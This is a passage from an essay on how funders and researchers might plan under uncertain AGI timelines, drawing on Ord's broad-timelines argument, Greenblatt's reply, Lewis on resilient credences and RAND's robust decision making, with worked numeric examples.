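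An experiment could rule out other news as the cause of a change in decisions. A funder could obtain forecasts for several hundred small-grant applications and show its staff the forecasts for a random half. If the staff made different choices for that half, the forecasts caused the difference. One economist who commented on Abramovitch's post was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. Coefficient Giving would be a convenient place for another, because its grantmakers already predict the results of their grants and check those predictions later.

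It takes more data to show that the new choices were better, since a good decision can turn out badly. If forecasts raised the share of grants that succeed from 50% to 70%, a trial with about 90 grants in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of significance. If they raised it only to 55%, the trial would need about 1,600 grants in each group. A large funder might manage the first trial but probably not the second, so it could easily miss an improvement worth paying for.

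Decisions that depend on the date of AGI are much rarer. A funder may choose between a plan for short timelines and a plan for long ones only once or twice a decade, which is too few choices for an experiment. It could still publish its options and thresholds, as the Future Fund did, and ask an outsider to record, just before each major forecast arrives, what it would do without the forecast. Even then, the outcome of one choice would reveal little about whether the forecast had helped. A funder that chose the plan for short timelines in 2026 and saw no AGI by 2035 might still have made the right choice, if the chance of AGI by then had really been 60%.

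## Planning for a wide range of dates instead of narrowing it

A funder that can't show whether forecasts improve its decisions can still choose plans that depend less on them. Toby Ord argues for this in *Broad Timelines* (2026). He thinks the evidence probably won't settle when AI will transform the world until the transformation happens. He wants people to plan for the whole range of timelines instead of arguing over whether they are short or long.

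Ord forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this milestone because most work on making AI go well has to take effect before then. In March 2026 his median was 2038 and his 80% interval was 3 to 100 years away. Ord gave the same median in a July interview, which Wiblin (2026) summarises in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

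A commenter objected that people could argue for years about whether AI had become able to take over. Ord accepted that the milestone was vague but knew of no precise one that would be as useful to planners. For example, a forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs might depend mostly on the last few jobs, including some that the law reserves for people, and a planner would still have to work out how that date related to the real deadline. This is a good reason to plan with the vaguer milestone, but its vagueness means nobody will be able to score Ord's forecast precisely.

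### Why the range should be so wide

Well-informed people from several fields have disagreed for years about when AGI will arrive, and each lacks some information the others have. When two equally good experts disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth half the time, so neither can justify a narrow range that excludes the other's dates.

One way to act on this is to average the experts' distributions. If one expert in four gives a 50% chance of transformative AI within two years and the other three give 5% each, the average is about 16%. If the first expert had said 20%, it would be about 9%. So a broad distribution should still change when some experts get new evidence. Ord's figures predate the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so anyone who gives that group much weight should probably now put more than Ord's 10%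 on the next three years.

Ord also points out that individual forecasters have wide ranges of their own. Kokotajlo has a reputation for short timelines, and in the forecast that Ord used, his most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028. But he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. Ord split the distribution by US presidential term:

| Term | Chance that the AI arrives |
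|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be preparing for the wrong one almost two times in three.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, doubted that the late end of such a forecast is very informative. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said the AI Futures Project has spent far more time modelling fast scenarios than slow ones. A late date could also mean either that AI is very hard to build or that a war has destroyed civilisation, which have very different implications. Ord replied that planners need to know when AI *will* exist, including any delay from a moratorium, whereas many forecasters seem to predict when it *could* exist. A researcher deciding whether to look for new alignment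 methods has the extra years to work in, whatever caused the delay.

Changes in the late end of Kokotajlo's range support Wiblin's doubt. In March his 80% interval ended after 2050, but by July it ended in 2040. A limit that moves by ten years or more in four months can't rest on much evidence. The early end of the range is easier to study, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. Ord's argument is therefore better support for starting with a wide range than for giving up on narrowing any part of it.

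### How much better a slow project has to be

Ord's main example is a book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan, write and publish it and find readers, and he gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive first. The book's expected value is therefore 80% of what it would be if it were sure to be in time. To match a faster project that is certain to finish in time, the book has to be worth 1.25 times as much as that project if it is also in time.

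Ord adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours work that pays off soon. Write $q$ for the chance of being too late, $n$ for the extra value of early work, and $r$ for how many times as much good the slow project would do if it finished in time. The slow project is the better choice when

$$r>\frac{n}{1-q}$$

If early work is worth double, so that $n=2$, the book must be worth 2.5 times as much as the fast project. (The doubling is only an illustration.) The requirement rises slowly at first:

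| Chance of being too late | Slow project must be worth | If early work is worth double |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times as much | 2.5 times |
| 40% | 1.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 10 times |

Based on the current Metaculus forecast, a five-year project started now has slightly more than a 50% chance of finishing after the first general AI system arrives. To be the better choice, it would have to be worth about 2.2 times as much as a fast one.

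A change in the forecast matters only if it moves the chance of being too late across one of these thresholds. Someone whose slow project is worth ten times as much can almost ignore the date, because the project remains the better choice until that chance passes 90%, or 80% if early work is worth double. Someone whose slow project is worth twice as much should switch if the chance rises from 20% to 60%, but not if it rises to 40%.

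A small change in a forecast matters only to someone close to switching plans. Suppose a book is worth 1.3 times as much as the fast project, and a study will move the author's estimate of the chance that the book will be too late from 20% to either 10% or 30%, with equal probability. The author would switch to the fast project at 30%, so the study raises the expected value of the five years' work by about 4%. That would justify spending up to ten weeks on the study.

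Ord guesses that about half of the people whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off would do better to switch once they allow for AI. Many of the others may be close to switching. Suppose half of slow projects pass a threshold of 2.5, and the share halves again each time the threshold is multiplied by 2.5. If the threshold doubles to 5, about 30% still pass, so a fifth of the people with slow projects would have to change their plans. A change in the forecast from 20% to 60% would therefore matter a lot to the field, even though many individuals could ignore it.

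The date matters more for projects that take decades. One advocate of reprogenetics, which would let parents influence their children's genes to raise intelligence, says that funders have refused several times because they expect AGI too soon. A project that needs 20 years keeps a tenth of its value if the chance of AGI within that time is 90%, and six tenths if the chance is 40%.

According to Wiblin's summary, Ord says that losing 20% or even 50% of a project's value hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as a faster one. His examples include the field of AI governance, which barely existed ten years ago, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities. He co-founded it in 2009, and it now has more than 10,000 members. But these projects succeeded, and others may fail. If one such project in ten does 30 times as much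 good as the faster alternative and the other nine do nothing, the average is three times as much. A 60% chance of being too late reduces that to 1.2 times, which is nearly enough to rule the slower project out.

### The case for aiming at short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, agreed with Ord about broad distributions but replied in the comments that most people should still focus on short timelines. He put the chance that AI research would be fully automated at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

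Greenblatt thinks work aimed at short timelines has more leverage, meaning it does more good if its scenario comes true, because fewer people are working on the problem now, the danger is greater if AI arrives soon, and people can make concrete plans for a world that still looks like today's. He also expects this work to be useful if AGI arrives later. A safety method developed for 2028 will probably still be of some use in 2038, but a plan that takes until 2038 may be useless if AGI arrives ten years earlier.

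Part of this disagreement is about the date itself. With a 20% chance of an early arrival, work on the early scenario needs four times the leverage to be worth as much as work on the later ones. With a 50% chance, equal leverage is enough. (Greenblatt's milestone should come earlier than Ord's, so their real disagreement is smaller than these figures imply.)

Forethought tried to estimate leverage and found that the date offering the most depends on the kind of work. Its two forecasters compared full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They judged that if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be worth 30 to 50% more with the 2035 date than with 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a tiny group to seize power. Cutting the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it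 by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers can plausibly achieve that larger cut in the 2027 scenario, but funders probably can't, because money takes time to spend well. For people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover, it tentatively favours the 2045 scenario. The forecasters said they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day, so the numbers are weak evidence, but the distinction between researchers and funders doesn't depend on them.

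The argument from transfer implies that people should do the urgent work now and leave the rest for later, if there is time. That makes sense for a research paper but not for anything that grows. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. If a movement grows by 20% a year, starting it five years late makes it 60% smaller at every later date.

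Acting on short timelines can also do harm. One reader replied to Greenblatt that Anthropic and other companies justify building more powerful AI partly by saying that it is coming soon anyway and that they should be at the front when it arrives. Others then have to keep up, which brings the date closer.

### Spreading effort across dates

According to Wiblin's summary, Ord recommends that governments and the AI safety community make sure somebody is preparing for AGI to arrive in each plausible period, while individuals specialise in the period that suits them. An employee of an AI company can do a lot within a year and should probably concentrate on short timelines, while a student who might become an influential official in 2036 should probably concentrate on long ones, even if their forecasts are identical.

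A funder can work out how to divide its money between the periods with Cotton-Barratt's assumption that each doubling of spending on either kind of work adds the same amount of good. If $p$ is the chance of an early arrival and work on that scenario has $n$ times the leverage, the best share for it is

$$s=\frac{np}{np+1-p}$$

With $p=20\%$ and $n=2$, the share is a third. If the chance rises to 25%, the share should rise to 40%, but that change helps only as much as a 1% larger budget would. If the chance instead rises to 60%, the share should rise to 75%, which helps as much as a 44% larger budget would. As in Cook's model, an error in the forecast does little harm unless it is large.

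The formula also assumes that small amounts of money are useful. Ord compares governments to the mayor of a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, and earthworks to divert the lava in case the second is. But half an earthwork may not divert anything, so a town that can't afford a whole one should put all its money into evacuation. Some projects in AI policy, such as an international treaty, may have a similar minimum size.

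Ord thinks most governments give too little weight to an early arrival, and some ministers will take "we don't know" as permission to assume whichever date they prefer. He suspects that the AI safety community is betting on short timelines rather than hedging, but he admits that it's hard to know what everyone is working on. Counting current projects by the year they are due to produce results would take a few weeks and might do more to balance work on short and long timelines than another forecast would.

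### When to stop thinking about the date

People who plan for a range still have to decide when they have thought about it enough. *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty* (Gregory Lewis, 2023) argues that they should stop once their credence is resilient, meaning that more thought is unlikely to change it much, even if they are still uncertain. Someone who insists on being 90% sure may never decide, because on some questions they will stay at 60% whatever they do.

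Lewis gives the example of someone who is 60% sure they should go to medical school. They expect a year of reflection to move this by about 20 percentage points, with roughly a 30% chance that they change their mind. After the year, they are 58% sure, and they expect another year to move this by only about 5 points, with a 6% chance that they change their mind. Lewis thinks they should now go, even though they are slightly less sure than before.

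Each successive year's value falls faster than its chance of changing their mind. If both wrong choices would be equally bad, Lewis's figures imply that the first year raises the chance of choosing correctly by about 9 percentage points and the second by about a quarter of a percentage point. Changes of mind are rarer in the second year, and they mostly happen when the two options look almost equally good.

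Lewis suggests that people judge how resilient their credence is by looking at how much it moved each time they learned something. If the swings are getting smaller, they can estimate how much more thought would change it. If someone's credence is 70% in the morning, 40% in the evening and 55% the next week, and the swings have stopped shrinking, Lewis would have them decide anyway, since more thought will probably change their opinion without improving it.

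A steady record can be misleading, though. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for AI to do all tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so a researcher who used Lewis's test in 2022 might have concluded that the forecast had settled. In the next survey, the date was thirteen years earlier. Lewis's rule is about whether to keep deliberating, and more deliberation in 2022 might not have predicted that change. But someone about to commit five years to a project needs a credence that will stay stable after new events as well as further thought.

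A person's credence can also stay steady because they keep consulting people who agree with them. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration hardly changed their minds, and no one can yet tell whether that was good judgment or stubbornness. Lewis recognises the problem and says that a credence should already take account of disagreement with other informed people. Taking account of that disagreement about timelines brings back much of Ord's broad distribution.

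Lewis also recommends trying an option for a few months when more thought has stopped helping, as long as the choice is easy to reverse. This is particularly useful for slow projects. An author may not know whether a book would do twice as much good as the alternative or ten times as much, and that difference matters more than whether the chance of the book coming too late is 20% or 60%. Drafting two chapters and showing them to readers could teach the author more about whether to continue than months of reading about timelines.

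Ord thinks "we don't know" is the best short answer to when AGI will arrive, because most people hear a single year as a promise. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that vague answers throw away information and that people should give their exact estimate along with how much they expect it to change with more thought. Ord's answer is safer for a headline, but Lewis's format is better for a funder, which needs a number to compare with its thresholds.

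### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

Planners outside AI have worked on this problem for decades. In the early 1990s, Robert Lempert and Steven Popper of the research organisation RAND were studying climate change and eastern Europe's move from communist economies to free markets, two subjects where they had little hope of making reliable predictions. This work led to robust decision making, which they describe as a search for plans that perform reasonably well compared with the alternatives whatever future arrives. Lempert, Popper and Bankes apply the method to sustainable development in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They ask which actions today fit people's long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring.

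Analysts start with a proposed plan rather than a forecast, and use forecasting models to run it through a very large number of plausible futures, without treating any one set of assumptions as the best guess. They then look for what the futures where the plan fails have in common. Lempert (2019) calls this stress-testing in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*. A funder could vary the date of AGI, the speed of progress afterwards, the leading country and the cost of hiring researchers. It might find that its plan fails only if AGI arrives within three years and progress then speeds up sharply. It would still have to judge how likely that is, but this is a narrower question than when AGI will arrive. Ord's book example similarly finds how high the chance of being too late must be before the plan stops being worthwhile.

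A robust plan can be mediocre under every timeline. Suppose the robust plan in the earlier three-plan example paid 65 under either timeline. It would never fall more than 55 short of the best plan, whereas the fast and slow plans could each fall 80 short, so a planner who wanted to limit the worst shortfall would choose it. Yet at every possible credence in short timelines, either the fast plan or the slow plan has an expected payoff at least 5 higher. At a credence of 80%, the fast plan's is 23 higher. The planner should therefore check how much expected payoff the robust plan gives up to limit the worst shortfall. Ord lists choosing the plan that minimises regret as a common mistake about timelines. People expect to feel foolish if AI makes years of their work obsolete, but that doesn't mean the work was a bad bet.

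Analysts also can't avoid probabilities entirely, because they have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Hardly any plan would work if superintelligence arrived next month. If analysts include that future, they may reject every slow project because of it, but to leave it out they have to judge it too unlikely to matter.

Lempert (2015) recommends seeking robustness through plans that adapt as new information arrives, which avoids some of the mediocrity. Suppose a five-year project is worth twice as much as a fast one if it finishes in time, and the chance of being too late is 40%. Its expected value is 1.2 times that of the fast project. After a year, news moves that chance to 10% or 70%, with equal probability. An author who can drop the project at 70% and spend the remaining four years on fast work raises the expected value to 1.3. The gain is about 8%, and it requires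 no forecasting beyond reading what other people publish.
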